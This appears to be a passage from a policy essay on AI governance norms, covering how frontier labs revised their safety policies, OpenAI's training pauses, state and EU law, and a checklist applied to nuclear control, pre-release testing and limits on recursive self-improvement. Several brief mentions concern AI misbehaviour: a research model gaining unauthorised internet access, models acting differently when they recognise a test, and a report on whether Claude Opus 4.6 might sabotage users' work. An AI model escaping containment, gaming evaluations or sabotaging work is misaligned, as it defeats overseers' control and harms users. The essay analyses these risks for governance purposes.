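Zhu also compared twelve pairs of successive policy versions from seven companies, covering 710 commitments, to see how individual commitments changed. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would trigger it. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

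That figure counts commitments as weakened if they became stronger in one way and weaker in another, though leaving those cases out lowers the share only to 70 per cent. It also excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, companies strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened or dropped 230. Neither total accounts for how important each commitment is, and a new duty to write a report hardly makes up for a lost promise to stop training. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu.

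Some individual changes are more informative than the totals.

| Company | Policy in September 2026 | A change since its first version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause training whatever its rivals do |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Removed "2x" as an example of how much AI must speed up AI research to cross a threshold |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
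| Microsoft | February 2026 | Reviews the policy at least every twelve months, not every six |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Google DeepMind's latest revision materially changed sixteen existing commitments and strengthened ten of them. Meta's strengthened more than it weakened by a small margin, and it added 57 new commitments. Meta's change for high-risk models is also less drastic than it looks, because the company still says it will release such a model only with strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

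Three of the companies also tied their restraint to what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's promise to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

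In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or will very soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

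These clauses put into writing the kind of condition that Bicchieri sees in any social norm. That isn't necessarily bad, because a company that announces when it will relax its safeguards gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge any adjustment, so rivals wouldn't have to guess whether it had made one.

The choice of condition matters a great deal, though. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful developer can start a cascade in reverse, because one reckless release permits every company with such a clause to relax, and each company that does may give others the same excuse. Anthropic's clause has a different problem. If two companies with the same clause were in a close race, neither would have to delay, even though that is when restraint is most needed.

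### Learning or drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are at risk of *normalisation of deviance*, a process that has preceded other disasters. People gradually accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers who were worried about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, although managers were supposed to require proof that it was safe.

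In this account, accidents can happen without anyone being reckless. Managers are under pressure to deliver and treat past success as proof of safety. Warnings get lost between departments, and overseers grow too close to the people they oversee. For example, Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI. Competition puts companies under pressure, every release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve, and the companies write, carry out and enforce their own policies. They admit that these conditions are consistent with normalisation but don't prove it, since the full evidence usually comes out only after a disaster. They also chose three cases that ended badly, so their cases can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid a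 disaster.

The companies reply that they revise their policies because they learn. Anthropic said it was replacing its old promises with "realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", while mapping the risks that it thinks the whole industry must address together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A policy that never changed would indeed be poor, given how little anyone knew about such systems in 2023.

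Barkett and colleagues propose using the timing of revisions to tell the two explanations apart. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalising deviance. In the second case, the wording should also become more permissive and the clauses about rivals more entrenched.

Nobody seems to have carried out this test systematically, but a few cases are suggestive. OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, and the changes it announced made its safeguards stricter, which looks like learning. Its April 2025 clause is explicitly about competition. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to classify. The company argued that some of its old promises were unrealistic for one company acting alone, not that its models had turned out to be safer than it feared.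 That is a reason based on competition, but Anthropic gave it openly, whereas the people in Vaughan's account don't notice that their standard is slipping.

The test has a weakness, because a rival's release can both add competitive pressure and provide new evidence about safety. A company can also be justified in loosening a rule if it learns that a danger it feared is small. An evaluator would therefore need to know what the company had learned as well as when it changed its policy.

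Zhu found that companies' public accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64 per cent of material changes clearly. They clearly identified 48 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30 per cent of those that weakened one. Warnings getting lost between departments would not explain why the omissions favour the companies. But the difference nearly disappears if a vague mention of the type of commitment counts as disclosure, so companies may be describing weakened commitments vaguely more than hiding them. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit in five revisions, but not for version 3.0. xAI published no account of its revisions.

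### What OpenAI did alone

A better test of a policy is what a company does when the policy becomes hard to follow. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them case by case under tighter controls. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards for a model at that level during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

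On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from the new security rules, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for the extra computing power.

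Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. A few days earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, but went ahead with preparing it for release under stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

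In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the racing argument, in which no company can stop unless the others do. OpenAI stopped twice without any agreement, and its written policy probably influenced what it did about Astra. But both pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and both followed failures of its own containment that it would have had to fix anyway. The second incident came about a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation, so the first round of repairs wasn't enough. The pauses therefore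 don't show that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

OpenAI doesn't think acting alone is enough. It has argued that a laboratory that holds back by itself can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Between the two pauses, Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research requires "more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory rules.

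### How a company policy became law

The safety policies are the clearest example of a company practice becoming law. METR proposed the idea, Anthropic adopted it in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own version that December. Companies then made it a shared promise in the Seoul commitments. In 2024 California's legislature tried to go much further with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for some catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

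A year later California passed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the gains from a leading model, so by the condition p × L > G the fine alone would deter only minor breaches. The fine's larger effect may be to give the state's attorney general a reason to investigate.

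Fining companies for breaking their own policies could also encourage them to promise less. There is no clear sign of this so far. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions before the law took effect, compared with 72 per cent afterwards, though twelve revisions are too few to settle the question. However, companies have begun to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a second document for regulators, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR's original proposal. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its promises about security audits into its second document in looser wording and did not mention this in its account of the revision.

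OpenAI wants the process to continue. Lehane calls it "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt similar rules and Congress eventually turns them into national law. He lists SB 53 and similar laws or bills in New York and Illinois among those OpenAI has supported, and says the company now backs some bills it had not endorsed before. Chesterman observes that technology companies generally accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals, so OpenAI's support for particular bills is some evidence of commitment. That support also serves OpenAI's interests, because a common rule on monitoring would impose similar costs on its competitors.

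The practice has also spread to Europe. Signers of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to maintain a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to regulators within five business days. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul.

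Law can also make a company's promises less precise. Until June 2026, xAI's policy allowed a model's release only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a lax standard, but an outsider could check it. The company replaced it with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which follows the wording of the European code but includes no number.

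## Eight questions for a proposed AI norm, applied to three cases

xAI made its promise harder to check when it replaced a number with a phrase, but that alone doesn't make a norm fail. States have broken some very clear rules and kept some vague ones. Anyone judging a proposal needs to know which weaknesses matter most, and researchers have drawn up several checklists to help.

### What the existing checklists contain

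Finnemore and Sikkink wrote their list partly because critics complained that norms research never predicted which norms would matter. They expect governments to accept a norm more readily when they need legitimacy, and when states that others admire already hold it. They also expect a norm to do better if it is clear, has a long history, concerns bodily harm or equality, or resembles an older norm. A war or depression can help a new norm by discrediting the ideas people held before. A shock changed the norm for medicines in the United States after a liquid drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans in 1937. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

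These are hypotheses, and some match the historical record only loosely. Almost all the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western states, which fits the idea that admired states set the example, but the United States and Britain adopted it late.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, arms control researchers Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the modern ban on cluster munitions, including many that failed. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can make it work when the limit is clear, they can comply and check that others do, and only a few states have to agree.

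Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts, who listed six factors, and Rebecca Crootof, who listed eight. Both consider a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor. The ban on blinding lasers had an advantage here because armies can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they gave up very little.

States' ability to comply with a norm is easy to overlook. States agreed to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, but the way submarines fight made the limits hard to keep. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans last better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances and not others. Drafters sometimes get the benefit of a complete ban by hiding the exceptions in the definition of the weapon. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid use "under any circumstances", but their definitions of the weapons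 are complicated.

The two checklists match on clarity, precedent and the importance of particular states, but differ on why anyone complies. Finnemore and Sikkink emphasise reputation and self-respect, while Scharre and Lamberth think armies hold back in the heat of war because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. For example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

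Each list also leaves out something important. Finnemore and Sikkink's hypotheses do not cover checking compliance, although *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on it. Scharre and Lamberth pay little attention to campaigners, and neither list covers what the people who would have to obey the norm are training and budgeting for.

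### The eight questions

The questions below combine the two lists with the evidence from game theory, wartime restraint and disputes over norms.

| Question | Evidence for a yes | What a no means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can an outsider apply the rule? | Rivals judge the same case the same way | Usually repairable by redrafting |
| 2. Would each key actor comply if the others did? | Its plans show that it prefers joint restraint to winning alone | Fatal, unless a penalty can change its mind |
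| 3. Would others see a breach in time? | They can detect it and respond before the violator gains much | Fatal if one breach could be decisive |
| 4. Would anyone bear the cost of punishing it? | Governments or customers have punished friends as well as enemies | Repairable, but fatal if temptation is strong |
| 5. Who promotes it, and what accepted norm supports it? | A well-connected organisation backs it and opponents already accept a similar rule | Repairable |
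| 6. Can the critical states and companies be won? | They are bargaining over terms | Fatal if one holdout defeats the purpose |
| 7. Would the organisations that must obey take it up? | They train, budget and promote people for compliance | Repairable, but often slowly |
| 8. Would it survive its first open challenge? | A body that both sides trust can hear the dispute | Repairable beforehand, much harder afterwards |

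Whether failing one question is fatal to a norm often depends on the answers to the others. If nobody gains by breaking a rule, it hardly matters that breaches can't be detected. The 1972 ban on biological weapons failed on detection and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but most members kept to it because they didn't want the weapons. If a secret breach could win a race outright, poor detection is fatal even when every actor has signed and the rule is well drafted.

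Adding up scores for the eight answers can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose someone scores each answer from 0 to 1 for the chance that this part of the norm will hold. One proposal scores 0.9 on seven questions and 0.05 on detection, and another scores 0.7 on all eight. The first has the higher total, 6.35 against 5.6, even though its detection will probably fail.

| Proposal | Average | Chance that all eight parts hold |
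|---|---|---|
| Seven scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.9⁷ × 0.05 ≈ 2% |
| Eight scores of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7⁸ ≈ 6% |

The average favours the first proposal, but if a norm needs all eight parts, the first proposal is less than half as likely to hold as the second. Multiplying the answers isn't right either, because it assumes that they are independent and that every part is necessary. A company that expects heavy punishment may comply without wanting to, and a norm that every actor wants to keep may not need punishment.

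Governing breakthroughs in transformative AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs on Dasdan's Tragedy Index, a composite score he describes as heuristic. The index may be useful for comparing whole problems, but someone drafting a norm needs to know what to fix and can't learn that from a single number. It is better to look first for an answer to the eight questions that would be fatal to the norm, then ask whether anyone could realistically change that answer.

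The next table gives short answers for three proposals. The reasons follow.

| Question | Human control of nuclear use | Independent testing before release | Limit on recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicable by outsiders | Yes for the launch order, no for AI advice | Partly | No |
| 2. Compliance if others comply | Yes, mostly | Probably | Doubtful |
| 3. Breach seen in time | No | Yes for a missing test, no for a poor one | No |
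| 4. Willing punishers | Probably | A few | None yet |
| 5. Promoters and older norms | Strong | Strong | Growing |
| 6. Critical actors | Partly won | Several companies won, governments divided | Not won |
| 7. Uptake inside organisations | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
| 8. Survival of a challenge | Probably | Uncertain | Unlikely |

### Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People who oppose leaving such judgements to machines often cite him, although he had to decide whether to believe a warning, and his superiors would have decided whether to launch.

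Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the principle in two declarations, neither of which Russia has joined. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

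The votes at the United Nations look much worse. Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that in the autumn of 2025 Mexico and other countries proposed a resolution to keep nuclear weapon systems under human control. The disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

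The full Assembly adopted the nuclear text on 1 December 2025. Every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against it, including those that had already promised human control (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*).

The most plausible explanation is that they object to other countries supervising their nuclear forces. The UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use. A government could vote against that text and still want a human to make the decision. UN votes on AI are often about who should be in charge, even when no weapons are involved. In November 2026 a committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, after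 the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

In late 2026 the norm still rests on declarations and national policy. Biden left office two months after his meeting with Xi, but by then Congress had made it American policy, in the defence act of December 2024, to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A binding international rule looks distant, because big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened even the November 2026 agreement on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

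The norm's great strength is that leaders have little reason to break it. A president who lets a machine order a launch gives up the most important power of the office and gains almost nothing, whatever other presidents do. The norm can therefore hold even though inspectors would struggle to find a few lines of software in a command bunker.

A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might be seriously tempted to make retaliation automatic, so that killing them wouldn't save the attacker. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, and it entered service in 1985. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Its designers had considered removing the officers too, but the military kept them. This is only one case, but it is encouraging evidence that armed forces want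 people in the chain of command even when they plan for an attack that kills their leaders.

States would largely behave the same way today without this norm, so a sceptic could call it a norm in name only. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the promise shallow, because it requires so little of states. It could still matter later. If warning times shorten and a general proposes automating the last step, an official who opposes the idea could point to a public commitment.

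The norm that a human must give the order to use nuclear weapons is probably already credible among the states that have endorsed it, but the wider norm that humans must also control the information behind the order is not. The weakest point is what counts as control. A president with six minutes to decide, looking at an AI system's threat assessment and recommended response, would satisfy the American and Chinese wording. The 2022 promise covers "informing" as well as deciding, but doesn't say how much of the analysis people must do or check themselves.

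A Russian statement would strengthen the narrow norm. To strengthen the wider one, the United States and China would have to agree on something more specific, such as requiring people to confirm an attack using a source that doesn't depend on the same AI system. Evidence that any nuclear state had automated the launch order would reverse the verdict, especially if rivals copied that state instead of condemning it.

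### Independent testing of frontier models before release

A norm of independent testing would require a qualified outsider to examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities and publish the findings before the developer releases it. A company's promise to test its own models would not be enough.

Parts of this already happen. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American government's AI safety institute access to major new models before release, and the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company later that year. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five are American, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so these examples are poor evidence of what Chinese developers expect of each other.

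Since 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required security assessments for many services before the public can use them, but the tests deal largely with forbidden political content. Both critical states are therefore familiar with testing models before release, though they mean rather different things by it. The Call for Control asks for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, which are closer to Western practice.

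The norm also has a strong precedent. Most people already expect someone independent of the maker to check a new drug or aircraft before they trust their lives to it. Campaigners can make this argument without persuading anyone that superintelligence is possible.

Compliance is a modest burden. A company that releases a model every three months and waits two weeks for testers gives up about 15 per cent of the time before its next release. If all its rivals wait too, no company falls behind by waiting. This looks like a stag hunt, or something close to one, although a company that was already behind might be tempted to skip the wait.

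A missing outside report is easy to detect because the release is public. But outsiders can't see whether the tester had enough time, whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, or whether the company changed the model afterwards. A test before release would also miss the risks from internal use that Apollo Research warned about.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests how a challenge might go. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google had described the early version as experimental. This is application contestation, because Google accepted that it should publish a report on a released model but disputed when a model counts as released. The letter shows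 that somebody was willing to object, but it had little consequence for Google.

Outside reviewers have been willing to criticise a company that lets them in. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted version of a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and judged that it generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR published that review in March, after customers had begun using the model. A norm of testing before release would need outside reviewers to deliver their findings before customers get access.

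The norm also needs a rule for what happens when a tester finds something alarming. The American arrangements leave that decision to the company. The European Union's code of practice goes further in asking signers to use independent evaluators, but it makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is sensible while there are so few evaluators, but it could also become an easy excuse for avoiding independent evaluation.

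This is the most likely of the three to become a credible new norm, and it could do so within a few years. It isn't one yet, because companies don't expect serious blame for releasing a model with a late or superficial test. Its weakest point is that nothing has to follow from a test's results, so a company can invite a tester, ignore the warning and still say it has complied.

The verdict would improve if a company delayed an important release because an outside tester objected, and its rivals treated that as normal. It would improve more if large customers or regulators refused models that lacked an outside report, because they could punish a company this way with little harm to themselves. The verdict would worsen if a leading developer released a model despite a tester's public objection and gained customers as a result. Other developers would then have good reason to treat testing as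 optional.

### How one would measure recursive self-improvement

A limit on recursive self-improvement must specify the quantity it limits. Developers already use AI in their research every day, so most proposals would allow this but limit how much AI speeds up the research or how far human control over it can fall.

One approach is to ask researchers how much faster they work with AI, which is easy but unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how AI accelerates developers, but fair controlled trials are difficult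 to run because many developers no longer want to do any of their work without AI.

Another approach is to measure the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and tests on a single scale using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of a model with capability C on a test of difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

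where a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because the method estimates every C and D together, it can compare models that never took the same tests. Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores over time before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

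The answer depends on several choices, including which kind of trend to fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists seven kinds, from a single straight line to an exponential curve. A straight line has no acceleration, while in some of the curves acceleration builds gradually and has no start date.

METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 using the two-line method and got a ratio of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that ratio, Anthropic would make about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. METR wouldn't be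 surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Even a perfect ratio wouldn't show that AI was the cause. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI, but is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the evaluators were at least confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

The effect on researchers may be much larger than the effect on the models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, so if only software speeds up, it has to do more than double for total progress to double. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software. The new software rate divided by the old one is then

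(2 − (1 − s)) / s = (1 + s) / s.

This is 3 if software accounted for half of earlier progress and 2.5 if it accounted for two thirds. Both values fall within Cotra's range of 2 to 3, which allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

Better software in turn comes from researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work. Multiplying the rate by 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The two figures are close, but Cotra's rests on simple assumptions and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

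### What happened to Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic already has a threshold for AI speeding up progress, which provides one test of whether such a threshold can work. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August, but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators.

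In early November Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later Cotra read METR's public assessment and concluded that the company had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models.

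The answers could differ without anyone being dishonest, because the threshold is close to the middle of METR's confidence interval and the same evidence supports either answer. Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders look and for announcing that it had met the threshold, but it was judging a warning threshold in its own policy. A rival government deciding whether a company had broken a treaty would face the same uncertainty with less evidence and much less goodwill.

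### A limit on recursive self-improvement

Detection is the most serious problem for the limit itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once without lastingly speeding up. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's estimate covers progress since October 2025, so the evidence had been building for about a year when METR published the estimate. A developer that progresses twice as fast as its rival for a year gains a lead equal to a year of the rival's progress. In the repeated game, a breach that stays hidden that long can be worth more than permanent restraint.

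It is also doubtful that each developer would comply even if the others did. Using AI to help with research makes every other goal easier to achieve, and a company that did so secretly would improve its products as well as its position in the race. Few parties would need to agree, which Scharre and Lamberth count as an advantage. But both of the governments that matter most would have to agree, and the US government has rejected international control of AI.

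The organisations that would have to obey a limit are moving away from one. Their researchers use AI every day, and their plans depend on it. The safety arguments for a limit have influential supporters inside the industry. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. The campaign for a limit has also grown quickly outside the companies. But neither these supporters nor the campaign has yet given companies much reason to expect restraint from their rivals.

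A different kind of limit would help with some of this. Scharre and Lamberth warn that early rules about a new technology often fail when they depend on technical details, because nobody can predict how those details will change. A limit could instead require particular people to approve each new generation of model before it takes over research tasks, with an outside evaluator present. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small step in this direction. An auditor can check dates and signatures far more easily than a speed-up of 1.9. But tired managers might approve whatever the AI recommends, which would leave the same doubt about human control as in the nuclear case.

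A numerical limit on recursive self-improvement isn't credible as of December 2026, and better wording alone wouldn't make it credible. Its weakest point is that outsiders can't measure a breach soon enough to respond. A procedural rule has a better chance among the few American companies that already admit evaluators, but it would restrain them only a little.

Several changes together would justify a more hopeful verdict. Developers would have to report the same measurements every few weeks, if not publicly then confidentially to evaluators their rivals accepted. Those evaluators would have to find that they could detect a speed-up within a month or two. The American and Chinese governments would also have to start bargaining over terms. A serious accident with self-improving AI might persuade them to, but it could just as easily make each more anxious to stay ahead.

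### Whether the questions only explain the past

One objection to all such checklists is that their designers knew which norms had succeeded. Anyone who studies the landmine ban will find reasons why it was likely to spread, but if it had failed, they could have found reasons for that too. There are also many ways to fit eight questions to the past, since yes-or-no answers alone allow 2⁸, or 256, patterns, far more than the number of norms that scholars have studied closely.

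Scharre and Lamberth reduce this problem by including failures, but they don't remove it, because some of their criteria are hard to judge independently of the outcome. They admit that it isn't obvious why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. People's horror at a weapon may be a result of armies banning it, as well as a reason for the ban. Price's work on chemical weapons raises the same doubt. The eight questions have this weakness too, since a norm that has already survived a challenge will look as if it was bound to survive.

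Forecasts are a better test, and a few already exist. Rosert and Sauer's 2020 forecast about the campaign against autonomous weapons has held up so far. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. Because Greenblatt had published a number, it was clear that he had to revise it.

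For the norms assessed here, a test might use events that will clearly have happened or not by the end of 2028. The percentages below are judgements based on the eight answers, listed beside those of an imaginary rival who assumes that little will change.

| Event by 31 December 2028 | From the eight questions | Little will change |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state openly claims a right to let a machine order a nuclear launch | 2% | 1% |
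| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish outside testers' findings with every frontier model they release in 2028 | 55% | 10% |
| The United States and China publicly accept the same numerical limit on AI-accelerated research | 2% | 1% |

One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the companies publish those findings, the checklist scores (0.55 − 1)², or about 0.20, and the rival scores 0.81. If they don't, the checklist scores about 0.30 and the rival 0.01.

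The nuclear and self-improvement cases would hardly show whether the checklist forecasts better than its rival, because in each case both forecasts are that nothing will happen. Cases where the forecasts differ are more useful, but a single one proves little. If the rival gets 60 per cent of its yes-or-no forecasts right and the checklist's true rate is 75 per cent, a standard statistical test would need about 60 proposals to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

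There are probably enough proposals for that, if researchers include obscure ones from medicine, finance and the environment as well as famous ones about weapons. Two people should answer the eight questions separately for each proposal, before anyone knows how it will turn out, and publish their answers with the forecast. If they often disagree about whether an outsider could apply a rule, that question is too vague. Researchers should stop treating an answer as fatal if proposals keep succeeding despite it.
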